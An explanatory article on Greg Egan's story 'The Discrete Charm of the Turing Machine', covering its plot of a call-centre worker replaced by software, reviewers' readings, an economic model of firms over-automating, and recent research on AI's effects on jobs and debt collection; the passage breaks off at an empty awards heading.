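# Greg Egan's "The Discrete Charm of the Turing Machine" and AI job displacement

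## What happens in the story?

"The Discrete Charm of the Turing Machine" is a science fiction story by the Australian writer Greg Egan about a man who loses his job, suspects that software has taken it, and tries to find another way to support his family. The American magazine *Asimov's Science Fiction* published it in its November/December 2017 issue. It is a novelette, which science fiction awards define as a story of 7,500 to 17,500 words. Its subject is technological unemployment, in which people lose work because machines or software do it more cheaply, and not enough new work replaces it.

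Egan was born in Perth in 1961, took a degree in mathematics and worked as a computer programmer, mostly in support of medical research, before he began writing full time in 1992, as he told Russell B. Farr in the *Piffle interview* (1997). He became known in the early 1990s for hard science fiction, in which writers try to get the science right. Much of his work is about mathematics, physics and the nature of consciousness.

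The story came first among the fiction in the last issue of the magazine's fortieth-anniversary year, according to Sanford (2017), *"Nine Lattices of Sargasso" in Asimov's Science Fiction*, an announcement by another contributor. Most contributors marked the anniversary with a short appreciation of the magazine, printed with their stories. The contents list in LibraryThing's *Asimov's Science Fiction* shows eleven appreciations for thirteen stories, with Egan's directly after his story. The form was loose enough that Rick Wilber used his to remember his father, a professional baseball player, and Jason Sanford wrote about his grandfather's science fiction collection.

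The editor Jonathan Strahan reprinted the story in *The Best Science Fiction and Fantasy of the Year: Volume Twelve* (2018), according to Worlds Without End's *The Discrete Charm of the Turing Machine*. It is also the first story in *Instantiation* (2020), a collection of eleven stories that Egan published himself. *Asimov's* put it online in 2018, along with nearly all the other finalists for its annual readers' awards.

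### The title

A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It consists of a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the head reads a symbol. The rules use that symbol and the machine's current state to determine what to write in the square, which way to move along the tape, and which state to enter next. The steps are discrete, which in mathematics means that they are separate and countable, with nothing in between. With the right rules and enough tape, a Turing machine can carry out any computation that a modern computer can. Egan had already used the idea in his story "Wang's Carpets". In a passage quoted on akkartik.name (2015), a character who doesn't know the term has a library put the knowledge of it directly into his mind.

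The rest of the title comes from Luis Buñuel's film *The Discreet Charm of the Bourgeoisie* (1972), a comedy about well-off friends who repeatedly try and fail to have dinner together. Egan changes "discreet" to "discrete" and replaces the bourgeoisie, or middle class, with the machine. (The word *discret* in the film's French title can mean either.) "Discreet" also suits the plot, because Dan, the main character, comes to wonder whether machines are arranging people's lives without telling them.

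### The dismissal

Dan works in a call centre cubicle, talking to debtors for a company called Thriftocracy. Kiera Lesley's review, *"The Discrete Charm of the Turing Machine" by Greg Egan*, describes it as a debt purchasing and consolidation firm. Such firms buy debts that people owe to other lenders, or combine several debts into one, and make their money from the repayments.

The story opens in the middle of such a call. Dan speaks through what Egan calls an "out stream avatar", software that changes the caller's appearance to appeal to the other person, as Paul Fraser explains in SF Magazines' *Asimov's Science Fiction v41n11&12, November/December 2017*. Fraser also quotes the next scene at length.

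When Dan returns from a break, his computer wakes and a window opens showing a woman he has never seen. She is calling on behalf of Human Resources, and she asks him to empty his cubicle. He should take everything now, because he can't come back once he has left the floor. Dan wonders whether this is a prank, but a padlock icon beside the address, which gives the name Ruth Bayer, implies that the connection is authenticated. He protests that he has been over target every week this quarter. Ms. Bayer answers that his bonuses have reflected that, and that the company must "fine-tune our assets to maintain an optimal fit". She smiles and ends the call. Before he can ring back, every window on his screen closes and the system logs him out.

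He sits still for ten or fifteen seconds, then habit takes over, because a blank screen means it is time to leave. He packs three framed photographs next to the towel in his gym bag and abandons his plants. On the way out he keeps his eyes on the carpet so that his colleagues won't have to find something to say in the twenty or thirty seconds they could give him before the company docked their pay. He remembers a man he barely knew who had left in tears a year or so earlier. At the time, he had rolled his eyes and wondered whether the man had expected a farewell party.

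At the elevator he decides to go up to the seventh floor and demand an explanation. His performance figures have been rising, so he thinks there must have been a mistake. He asks for seven, but the elevator replies, "Ground floor." He asks again, more firmly, and the doors close and it takes him down.

The scene is funny and rather exact. Nobody gives Dan a reason, and by the time he thinks of asking for one, he is already locked out of the computer and the elevator. It isn't clear that he has spoken to a human being. The padlock confirms only the address, and the reader has just watched Dan do his own job through an avatar, with a face that software has adjusted to please. Egan does not press the point in this scene, but the reader has grounds to wonder whether Ms. Bayer is human.

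The scene also shows that Dan is a telephone worker with sales targets, although Dozois (2018) calls him a programmer in *Gardner Dozois Reviews Short Fiction*. A later passage shows that Dan has long resented being told to learn to code.

### The search for work

Dan goes home to a family that Yev, on the Goodreads page for *Instantiation*, calls "an average Australian family". His wife is a nurse, and at first her wages support them while he looks for a job. Society has not collapsed. Lesley describes the story as set when meaningful work for everyone is starting to disappear and nobody has yet found a good response, so people keep applying for jobs and following the old advice, even though both work less and less well.

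Dan soon comes to suspect that the AI systems doing his old job were programmed using his own skills, according to Horton (2018), in *Rich Horton Reviews Short Fiction*. Lesley says only that he suspects the company has given his work to a machine. Other readers treat it as fact. Oleksandr Zholud, also on Goodreads, writes that Dan "loses his job to an algorithm that surveyed his work", and the blog Call to Reason, in *Instantiation*, describes employers who capture their workers' skills by machine learning and then fire them. Dan had thought his good results were a reason to keep him, but they may have been what made him worth copying. Lesley opens her review with a line from page 21 of the magazine, about a third of the way into the story: "surely the planet still needed more than one person with the same skills?"

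Dan's search goes badly, and Horton calls it hopeless. According to a summary from the review site Rocket Stack Rank, reproduced by the Australian literature database AustLit, Dan is looking for anything that machines have not already taken over. There is not much left, and "what he does find is rather strange".

Then his wife, a nurse, loses her job too, which had been the family's fallback. One Goodreads reader mentions "bot nurses" among the story's inventions, which suggests that they replaced her, and Horton hints in the outline that teachers are in trouble as well. Before she lost her job, Dan could blame his own job loss on having an unlucky skill, but now they are both out of work despite doing very different jobs.

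Much of the story consists of Dan's meetings with people in the same position, which Lesley thinks matter more than Dan's own case. Each copes differently. According to Soh in *A collection of fascinating Hard SF stories by Australian writer Greg Egan*, one is a parent who apparently makes a living by secretly writing a pornographic novel every month. Another is a relative who believes that the machines are out to get him. Horton describes a "conspiracy nut", probably the same man, who says he has evidence that AIs have taken over everything. Lesley mentions others who lose faith in themselves, or who seek justice and don't get it.

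Dan's thinking hardens over the story. In the elevator, he still assumes that someone upstairs has made a mistake and will correct it if he can only get to the seventh floor. Later, in a passage that Jacob Williams quotes on Goodreads, the choices left seem to be to move to the countryside and live by subsistence farming, or to stay and fight for some control with the only weapons that still work, programming skills. Dan had always hated the idea that everyone in the world should learn to code. It struck him as preaching, about as reasonable as telling everyone to become Rastafarian. But he now reflects that nobody in a zombie apocalypse complains about having to learn to sharpen sticks, and he sees learning to code as a way to hurt his enemy.

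### The ending

As the money runs short, Dan tries a desperate plan to get some, and in Soh's account it suddenly appears to succeed. This troubles him, as he has already come across the parent with the improbable income from monthly novels. Antti Värtö, another Goodreads reviewer, notes that many of the families hit by technological unemployment in the story find some other way to earn, then corrects this to "Uncannily many." So many strokes of luck in one neighbourhood start to look like a pattern, and Dan's plan fits it. Soh asks whether this could be another scheme by the machines, this time for the people they have put out of work.

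Reviewers differ on how clearly the story explains what is behind the automation. Dozois writes that the hero learns a "sinister secret", which makes the ending sound like the exposure of a plot. Soh more cautiously describes Dan as left wondering, and Horton says the story quietly reaches a "subtle conclusion". Dozois gives the story only half a sentence and gets the hero's occupation wrong, so Soh and Horton are safer guides to how it feels to read. Call to Reason gives the most specific explanation, which is that the system strings people along at the edge of survival through "unthinking algorithms" that have learned how best to deal with this problem, as they have with others. If that is right, there is no conspirator for Dan to unmask. His relative has correctly noticed that software now influences how everyone around him lives, but is mistaken in thinking that it bears him a grudge.

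Readers describe the mood of the last pages in nearly opposite terms. Call to Reason finds the picture very depressing. Williams thinks the central idea is both a Kafkaesque nightmare and a fairly optimistic vision, which makes sense if nobody asked Dan's family about the arrangement that keeps them fed. Lesley finds the ending hopeful for a modest reason. No one in the story has worked out what to do about the disappearance of work, and Egan offers no solution, but he ends with what one person can do to help himself.

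## How does AI take people's work in the story, and who pays them afterwards?

In Egan's story, automation seems to start with a worker who is good at the job. In skill copying, a company records how someone works and trains software on the recordings until it can do the same job. In *Gary K. Wolfe Reviews The Best Science Fiction and Fantasy*, Wolfe (2018) finds the opening's case that this could happen "disturbingly convincing".

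### Copying a worker

Phone sales is an easy job to copy because all of it passes through the employer's computers. A company like Thriftocracy can store what each debtor said, what Dan answered and whether the debtor agreed to the deal. With enough calls, software can learn which answers tend to work. The avatar also makes the switch easier, since the debtors never saw Dan's real face and might not notice when software replaced him. Dan's bonuses paid him for the deals but not for any later use of the recordings.

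Copying also changes how many good workers an employer needs. Dan can make only one call at a time, so a company that wants twice as many calls has to hire a second person. Software can make as many calls at once as the company's computers can handle. Once software has Dan's skills, the planet may not need even one person with them, though Dan thinks it must still need more than one. His excellent sales record doesn't help him much, because any employer who would value it might prefer to buy the software.

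The software doesn't have to be as good as Dan, either. Lesley asks what happens when services get worse but remain good enough. A lender can accept a less persuasive caller if it loses less in repayments than it saves in wages. When software replaces a nurse or a teacher, the hospital or school saves money, while patients and pupils put up with most of the drop in quality.

Dan only suspects the skill copying. His wife does lose her nursing job, but it is less clear how her employer manages without her. Recordings of phone calls can't teach a machine to lift a patient, so replacing her would take robots, or software that did enough of the monitoring and paperwork for the hospital to employ fewer nurses. Horton calls the theory of a complete AI takeover crazy, before adding that Dan's wife then loses her job too.

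### Why the usual remedies fail

People who lose their jobs usually look for similar ones, but that only works if another employer still wants their skills. Retraining takes months or years, and the new skill has to stay valuable long enough afterwards to justify the effort. Software that learns by watching people work may learn it first, and meanwhile other people who have lost their jobs are signing up for the same few courses.

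The law doesn't help much. Lesley mentions characters "seeking frustrated justice", and it is hard to see what Dan could sue for, since employers can generally cut jobs they no longer need and usually own the records of work done for them. Some economists have proposed giving people property rights over the data they produce. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) considers a version in which each worker has an AI agent to bargain with the employer. This would give Dan something to sell, but perhaps not for long, because a company needs to buy the skill only once and his colleagues could offer it for less.

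A second wage insures a family against losing the first. This works well when the two jobs are at risk for separate reasons. A phone salesman's and a nurse's normally would be, since a bankruptcy at Thriftocracy wouldn't have affected the hospital. But automation that spreads across occupations can take both wages within a short time.

### The demand problem

Firms that replace their workers also take away wages that people would spend on their products. This is especially awkward for a debt company, because people without an income can't repay their debts. An example with invented numbers shows how employers can still end up doing this to their own customers.

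Ten identical firms on an island share the islanders' business equally. Each employs 100 people at $50,000 a year. Software can do each job for $20,000 a year, so a firm saves $30,000 a year for every worker it replaces. Each worker spends $40,000 a year at the ten firms and the rest off the island. Workers who lose their jobs find no other income, so each lost job costs the ten firms $40,000 a year in sales, or $4,000 each.

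If one firm replaces all its workers, it saves $3 million. The islanders then spend $4 million less, but the firm bears only a tenth of that loss, $400,000. It gains $2.6 million overall, and each of its nine rivals loses $400,000. The table gives the change in one firm's yearly profit.

| | The other nine keep their workers | The other nine automate |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm keeps its workers** | No change | $3.6 million loss |
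| **This firm automates** | $2.6 million gain | $1 million loss |

Each firm is $2.6 million better off if it automates, whatever the others do. So all ten automate, and each ends up $1 million worse off than if none had. Their 1,000 former workers lose $50 million a year in wages. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the owners could all foresee this from the table and still automate.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas work out the general case. They write *s* for the saving on each automated job, *N* for the number of competing firms and *ℓ* for the sales that all the firms together lose when one job goes. The last of these is

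*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*

where *w* is the wage, *λ* is the share of their income that workers spend in the industry, and *η* is the share of lost wages that they get back from new jobs, benefits or anything else. On the island, *λ* is 0.8 and *η* is zero. A firm gains by automating if *s* is greater than *ℓ*/*N*, its own share of the lost sales. The firms as a group gain only if *s* is greater than *ℓ*. When *s* lies between the two, they all automate and they all lose.

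In a more realistic version of the model, each further job is harder to automate than the last, so firms may stop partway. Competing firms still automate more than is best for their joint profits. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, there are a very large number of firms, AI costs 30% of a wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, and 30% of lost wages are replaced. The firms automate twice as much as they would if they acted together. A monopolist would not automate too much, because it would bear the whole loss of sales itself. In the model, AI that produces more than a human worker makes the problem worse, since each firm also hopes to take customers from its rivals, but these gains cancel out when every firm automates.

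The island result, however, depends on what the software costs to run. If it were free, each firm would save $5 million and lose $4 million in sales, so every firm would gain while its former workers had nothing. If Thriftocracy's copy of Dan costs very little to run, the story's employers could be profiting greatly from replacing their workers.

### Can demand recover?

The standard reply is that competition can force firms to pass their savings on as lower prices, which leaves customers with more to spend on other things. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that when AI raises output, each dollar buys more, so their dollar figures understate what people can consume. But lower prices alone can't support a family with no wages.

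When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add owners' spending to their model, the problem shrinks, but it disappears only if owners spend at least *ℓ*/*s* of the saving in the same industry. On the island that fraction is 40/30, so owners would have to spend more than the whole saving, which they can't do.

This is a demanding test, because the model covers a single industry and treats money spent outside it as lost. In a whole economy, the owners' money and the $20,000 a year for software would become somebody else's income. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that modelling a single industry understates the danger, since layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all the others. That is true, but some of the gains spread too. Their model is more convincing as an explanation of why competing firms don't hold back from automating than as a forecast that demand will collapse everywhere.

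The strongest part of the reply is that new tasks and occupations have largely made up for the ones that machines took over in the past. If the island's former workers got back a quarter of their wages, the lost sales would fall to $30,000 per job and the firms would break even. If they found better-paid work than before, automation would increase demand, and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas allow for this possibility, but point out that people displaced in the past have suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. They regard their result as a weakness in how competition works, and don't claim that the crisis has arrived.

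The economist Benjamin Jones gives another version of the reply in Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks*. He argues that automation never takes over everything, because it creates bottlenecks that only people can clear, and these can support well-paid work. But he worries about one exception, "mediocre AI". Economists have a similar worry about what Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call "so-so" automation, which replaces workers without making production much more efficient. The worker loses a full wage, but the saving is too small to cut prices by much or pay for many new jobs. Good-enough substitutes can easily be so-so automation. On the island, the expensive software is what leaves everyone worse off.

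All these remedies take time, and Egan sets the story before they could have much effect. It is therefore surprising that so many of Dan's neighbours soon have money coming in.

### Luck, enterprise or a scheme?

A few of these incomes could be luck, since people do sometimes find an unlikely way to make a living just as their savings run out. A neighbourhood full of such people is much less likely, so one reader's phrase "uncannily many" is apt.

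These jobs could also be the new work that the standard reply predicts. New occupations often sound silly at first, and a parent who writes a pornographic novel every month may have found a market. But formula fiction is hardly safe from software that can already talk debtors into a deal, so the parent needs readers who prefer these novels to an endless supply of cheap ones. The summary that AustLit reproduces calls the work Dan finds "rather strange". If this explanation is right, the work should seem less strange once it has customers.

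A hidden scheme would explain why the incomes are so common and so odd. It would have to pay people enough to keep them solvent, through jobs just plausible enough that they didn't ask questions. But it is hard to say who would fund it. On the island, a firm that gave a former worker a dollar would get back only eight cents in sales, because the worker would spend 80 cents and a tenth of that would go to the firm. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reach a similar result for profit-sharing, where a firm free to choose its own rate would share nothing. Even if all ten firms paid together, they would get back only 80 cents for each dollar, so they would need some reason besides sales to fund the scheme.

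Dan's old trade suggests a motive. A company that has bought people's debts gets repayments from them as well as any sales, so it has more to gain from keeping them just solvent than a company that only sells to them. Every business also benefits from social peace, although no single firm would want to pay for it. Lesley asks how corporations would plan for the fallout of their own "ultimate end game", and a quiet arrangement among large creditors would be one answer.

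Such an arrangement might not need a planner. Suppose a lender's software is built only to increase repayments and has some control over who gets small contracts or sales. It could learn by trial and error that debtors with a little income repay more than debtors with none, and begin to steer work towards debtors. Nobody at the company would have to decide to deceive anyone. This fits the interpretation on the blog Call to Reason that unthinking algorithms are behind the families' survival.

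The critics' accounts of the ending support these explanations to different degrees. Dozois writes of a "sinister secret" behind the automation, which suggests a deliberate scheme. This is weak evidence, because the same half-sentence makes Dan a programmer, although the opening passage in SF Magazines has him selling by phone. Soh asks whether the money could be "yet another plan by the machines" but doesn't answer. That seems closer to Dan's own position, since he has noticed a pattern and his good luck fits it suspiciously well, but he can't tell from this who is responsible.

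Wolfe thinks the story turns into "consumerist satire" like the early work of Frederik Pohl, an American science fiction writer. He doesn't say which work he means, but "The Midas Plague" (1954) is a good comparison. In it, robots produce so much that poor people have to use up a quota of goods. Pohl's joke is that an automated economy still needs people as customers. If Egan is making a similar point, whoever or whatever is behind the scheme is keeping Dan's neighbours in business because the economy still needs their spending, even though it no longer needs their work.

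Lesley's hopeful reading, that one person can still help himself, depends a good deal on where the money comes from. Dan has helped himself if his plan works because he found something people want. If a hidden system made it work, he has passed a test he didn't know about, and Lesley's reading can still hold only in a weaker form, that it is sensible to act even when no one can tell which actions matter.

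For Horton, the "subtle conclusion" also concerns what makes human lives worthwhile. That question remains even if Dan finds out who is paying. People get more from a job than money, including the belief that someone needs what they do. A scheme that disguises support as earnings lets them keep that belief when it is no longer true. Among the critics' readings, Horton's and Soh's fit together best, since both allow the ending to be unsettling without exposing a villain.

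### Hidden support and basic income

The open alternative to the suspected scheme is a basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no requirement to work. Lesley notes that fiction about automation often takes up the idea. Like the scheme, a basic income would keep people fed and buying things, but everyone would know the amount and where it came from.

Basic income doesn't remove the reason to automate. Suppose a government used money from outside the ten firms to pay each of the island's 1,000 workers $10,000 a year, whether or not they still had jobs. They would spend $8,000 of it at the firms, so every figure in the table would improve by $800,000. A firm would still gain $2.6 million by automating. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reach the same conclusion for a basic income paid from general revenue, though they don't extend it to every design. They add that higher profits could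 attract new firms. Each firm would then bear a smaller share of the lost sales and have even less reason to hold back. They still see value in the payment because it raises living standards and buys time.

They would also tax each automated job by the amount of sales it costs other firms. On the island the tax would be $36,000, more than the $30,000 saving, so no firm would automate.

The hidden scheme does better than basic income on this narrow point because it pays only people who have lost their jobs. It replaces part of their wages, which reduces the sales lost to each layoff. If it replaced half their wages, the lost sales per job would fall from $40,000 to $20,000, and the firms as a group would profit from automation. But this would cost $25 million a year, and openly paid wage insurance or severance could have the same effect.

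The open versions give the people who receive the money some control. They can plan around a known payment, refuse bad work, and vote for a government that promises to raise the payment. Dan's neighbours can do none of this if they don't know that anyone is supporting them. They also have to keep working for the money. The parent who writes the monthly novels has to keep writing them, perhaps for no readers, and can't find out what would make the money stop.

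## How does the story's picture compare with the evidence on AI and jobs?

When Egan wrote the story, the best-known forecast came from the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated in 2013 that 47% of American jobs were in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They rated telephone salespeople among the most vulnerable workers and nurses among the least. Their figure was an estimate of what machines could technically do, though many people took it as a forecast of unemployment. Thirteen years later, far fewer than 47% of jobs have disappeared. American unemployment fell to 4% in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), although forecasters had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs that month.

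### Can software copy a good worker?

The closest real case of skill copying comes from customer support. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, and compared agents who had it with those who did not yet have it. Their study appeared as a working paper in 2023 and in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour. The gains went mainly to newer and less skilled staff. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports that the best agents benefited little.

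A likely reason is that the software had learned the habits of the best agents and passed them on to everyone else. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a later field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the evidence as consistent with this. So Egan was right that software can learn some of what makes a worker good. But the company in the earlier study gave the copied skill to other workers, and fewer of them left their jobs. Its top agents lost some of their advantage over colleagues but still had work, which put them in a milder version of Dan's position.

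An AI assistant can still lead to job losses. If agents resolve 14% more issues per hour and the number of issues stays the same, the company needs about 12% fewer hours of work. Whether it cuts staff depends on whether better or cheaper support brings in more business.

The Alibaba results were less impressive. AI improved the agents' conversations with customers but not how often they solved the customers' problems, and it disrupted the work of the top performers. This may mean that software can reproduce a good agent's manner more easily than the agent's judgement, although this evidence comes from only two companies.

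### AI debt collectors

Economists have also tested AI in Dan's own trade. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms* (2025), Choi, Huang and colleagues studied records of more than 22 million overdue accounts at a Chinese consumer lender that had used AI callers since 2018. The software sorted each borrower's answer into one of seven categories and replied from a script, in a voice that borrowers could easily recognise as synthetic.

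The researchers made two comparisons. The first was between borrowers whose principal was just above and just below 300 yuan (about $42). The lender left nearly all debts at or below that amount to AI permanently, while people took over larger ones by the sixth day after the missed payment. The two groups were otherwise alike, so a jump in repayments at the cutoff shows the effect of the caller. The second was a randomised experiment with larger debts, in which people called half of the borrowers throughout, while AI called the other half from day two to day five before people took over.

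The table shows how much less the lender recovered when it used AI, in percentage points of the overdue payment.

| Days after the missed payment | Small debts, AI throughout | Larger debts, AI until day five |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 30 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 360 | 5 | 0.7 |

In the randomised experiment, the gap reached 12 points on day five, then narrowed quickly but never closed. Borrowers who had first heard from AI were one to two points more likely to miss each of their next twelve payments. Calls from inexperienced staff or at weekends were also less effective at first, but they did no lasting damage.

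Much of the difference seems to come from borrowers' promises to pay. On the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to make this promise to an AI than to a human, and more likely to break it if they did. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obliged to keep a promise to a machine. The human callers also rang more often, but this explains only a small part of the difference.

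Thriftocracy would have been foolish to replace Dan with this software. Even after Choi and colleagues subtracted callers' salaries, AI brought in less than people did, except on smaller debts, where the two did equally well. (They left out recruitment, training and pensions, which would favour AI, and the cost of developing the software, which would favour people.) The lender still gave AI the smallest debts, where it was a good enough substitute. When an upgrade helped AI collect three points more by day five, the people who took over on day six collected three points less, because the remaining cases were harder.

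The Chinese borrowers could hear that they were talking to a machine, but an avatar like Dan's would hide this. Choi and colleagues cite an experiment by Luo and colleagues (2019) in which AI callers were as good as proficient human callers at selling loan renewals. When customers were told at the start that the caller was an AI, its success rate fell by 80%. This suggests that Thriftocracy's avatars would remove one of the machine's main handicaps. It doesn't show that a disguised machine could do Dan's job, because accepting an attractive loan is much easier than repaying an overdue one.

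The software is also old, as the lender began testing the last version in the study in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. Newer systems use large language models, which can respond to things no script anticipated but have had trouble with bargaining. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) found that they conceded too much compared with human negotiators. *Everyone is unique* (2026) tested models on debtors with varied personalities, and most of the models succeeded less than 75% of the time.

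*Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) reports that companies were using language models on real customer calls by October 2026. The paper is about legal compliance. For example, a debt collector has to confirm that the debtor is on the line before mentioning the debt, and each creditor has its own version of the rules. The researchers trained a fairly small model on 2,506 conversations under 297 different procedures, so that it could follow new ones without retraining. None of these tests replaces a field experiment like Choi and colleagues', because lenders care whether borrowers pay, and whether they pay again the following month.

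Dan's manager may be easier to replace with software than Dan. *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection* reports a randomised trial with 7,839 borrowers in which an algorithm was better than collection officers at deciding whom to call. The same team of people made all the calls.

### How many jobs have gone?

The most detailed evidence on the scale of the losses comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning the share of tasks that current AI can do or speed up, and divided them into five groups.

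They found no sign of job losses across the economy. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs in 2022, there were 89 in 2026, which is 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had grown as fast as the others. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

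The firms in the payroll data mostly kept their experienced workers and hired fewer beginners, which is nearly the reverse of what happens to Dan. Young workers in exposed jobs didn't leave or lose them at a higher rate than before. In customer service, the large occupation most like Dan's, older workers' employment held steady or grew, according to a policy brief from the Stanford institute SIEPR. A more typical victim would be a 23-year-old who was never hired. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a study of California unemployment claims that suggests higher layoff rates among exposed workers with degrees.

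Experience may protect workers because AI is better at replacing knowledge that people can write down than knowledge they pick up through practice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues favour this explanation but call their evidence for it only suggestive. If this explanation is right, skill copying threatens that protection, because recordings of experienced people at work contain some of the knowledge they never wrote down. The support agents' assistant seems to have learned from such recordings.

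The Budget Lab at Yale University has looked for job displacement on a larger scale and found very little. With researchers at the Brookings Institution, it measured how the mix of occupations in the American labour market changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If AI were automating jobs widely, the share of people in the most vulnerable jobs should have fallen, but Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes a broadly stable market. Nolan (2025) reported that most of the changes in the mix had begun by 2021. The lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 still found no clear effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

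The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and a little over half of them were in the more exposed occupations. A 19% shortfall among those exposed workers is only about 1% of all jobs in the sample, which could easily go unnoticed in a measure of the whole labour market.

The payroll sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and it includes only firms that stayed with ADP throughout. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed group fell behind the least exposed by 13 percentage points in the payroll data but by only 2 in the survey, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. Some of the young people whom large firms didn't hire may have found jobs at small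 or new ones. But in professional, information and financial services, the two gaps are similar, at 23 and 21 points. The trouble for young office workers therefore looks real, though the 19% figure shouldn't be applied to the whole country.

It is harder to say how much of this AI has caused. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, and nearly half of their relative decline since mid-2020 only reversed that boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main estimate also falls from 18 points to 9 when they adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation. This could mean that something other than AI hurt graduates, or that AI is best at the kind of work graduates do. Remote work is another possible cause, since managers may be reluctant to train beginners remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the gap after adjusting for remote work, but another team, using online professional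 profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work explained much of the pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their figures as an early warning and don't claim that AI is the cause.

### Looking for work

Two studies from September 2026 seem to disagree about new graduates. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that early-career employment is down by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% for graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey and found no spike in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. They found no significant rise even when they included people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

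Part of the explanation is that unemployment figures don't count people who settle for worse jobs. The Census Bureau paper attributes some of the fall in earnings to graduates moving into lower-paying sectors, and a computer science graduate who works in a shop still counts as employed. Fairlie and Wu also looked at recent graduates as a whole, so problems in a few subjects might not show up in the average.

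Dan's long search for work fits the evidence better than his dismissal does. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026) combined the household survey with data on job openings and AI use. They found that since language models arrived, the chance of finding a job or switching jobs has fallen more for workers highly exposed to AI than for others. When employers keep their staff but hire few new people, an experienced worker is fairly safe until he loses his job and has to compete with beginners for the few openings.

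Some of the damage may also show up in pay. Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo. They estimate that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in highly exposed occupations after 2023, and by 24.3% for service workers, with no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found changes in employment but little change in pay. However, their data cover only base salaries, so they would not show cuts to commissions or to bonuses like Dan's.

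### What employers say

Employers' announcements are closer to the story. The recruitment and redundancy firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that American employers announce each month and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, up 71% from October (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). They blamed AI for 20,992 of these (28%), according to a Chinese report on the figures (CFi.CN, 2026, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*). That was more than 16 times the number they blamed on AI in October, so a few large announcements can change the monthly total a lot. AI had also been the most common reason for three straight months in the spring (Revell, 2026, *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month*).

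The types of employers citing AI for job cuts are changing too. Technology companies such as Block, Snap and Atlassian made headlines earlier in 2026, but consumer goods makers and insurers are now citing AI, the firm's Andy Challenger says in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Procter & Gamble plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record.

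These numbers need some caution because they count planned cuts, some spread over years, and rely on the employer's explanation. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is automating. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported in October that labour data didn't support the claims, and that a credible plan has to name the work that AI will change. Even if every claim is true, the 142,393 cuts blamed on AI from January to November come to less than 0.1% of American jobs.

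Total announced cuts were 41% lower in those eleven months than a year earlier, but more than half of the fall came from government, which had made exceptionally large cuts in 2025. Technology companies announced 16% more cuts than the year before.

### Have nurses and teachers followed?

In the story, Dan's wife loses her nursing job soon after he loses his, and teachers seem to be in trouble too. This part of Egan's picture has not come true so far. The job losses that researchers can link to AI are mainly in office work, and many healthcare jobs are among the least exposed to it.

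The best available comparison groups education, health and public administration, so it has no separate figures for nurses or teachers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, among young workers in these sectors, the most exposed occupations had fallen only 7 points behind the least exposed by 2024 in the payroll data. In the government survey, the most exposed occupations had moved 25 points ahead, though about half of that lead may come from a change in how the survey weights its answers. Neither result resembles the decline in professional and financial offices.

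Hospitals are cutting some jobs. Employers in health care and health products announced 7,345 cuts in November 2026, but Blumenfeld links these to changes in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. The sector's announced cuts for the year were also down 7%. For now, a family like Dan's could still rely on a nurse's wage.

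## How was the story received, and where does it stand in Egan's work?

Reviewers in 2017 and 2018 had almost none of this evidence about AI and jobs and judged the story mainly as fiction. Most liked it. It was a finalist for two awards but won neither.

### Awards

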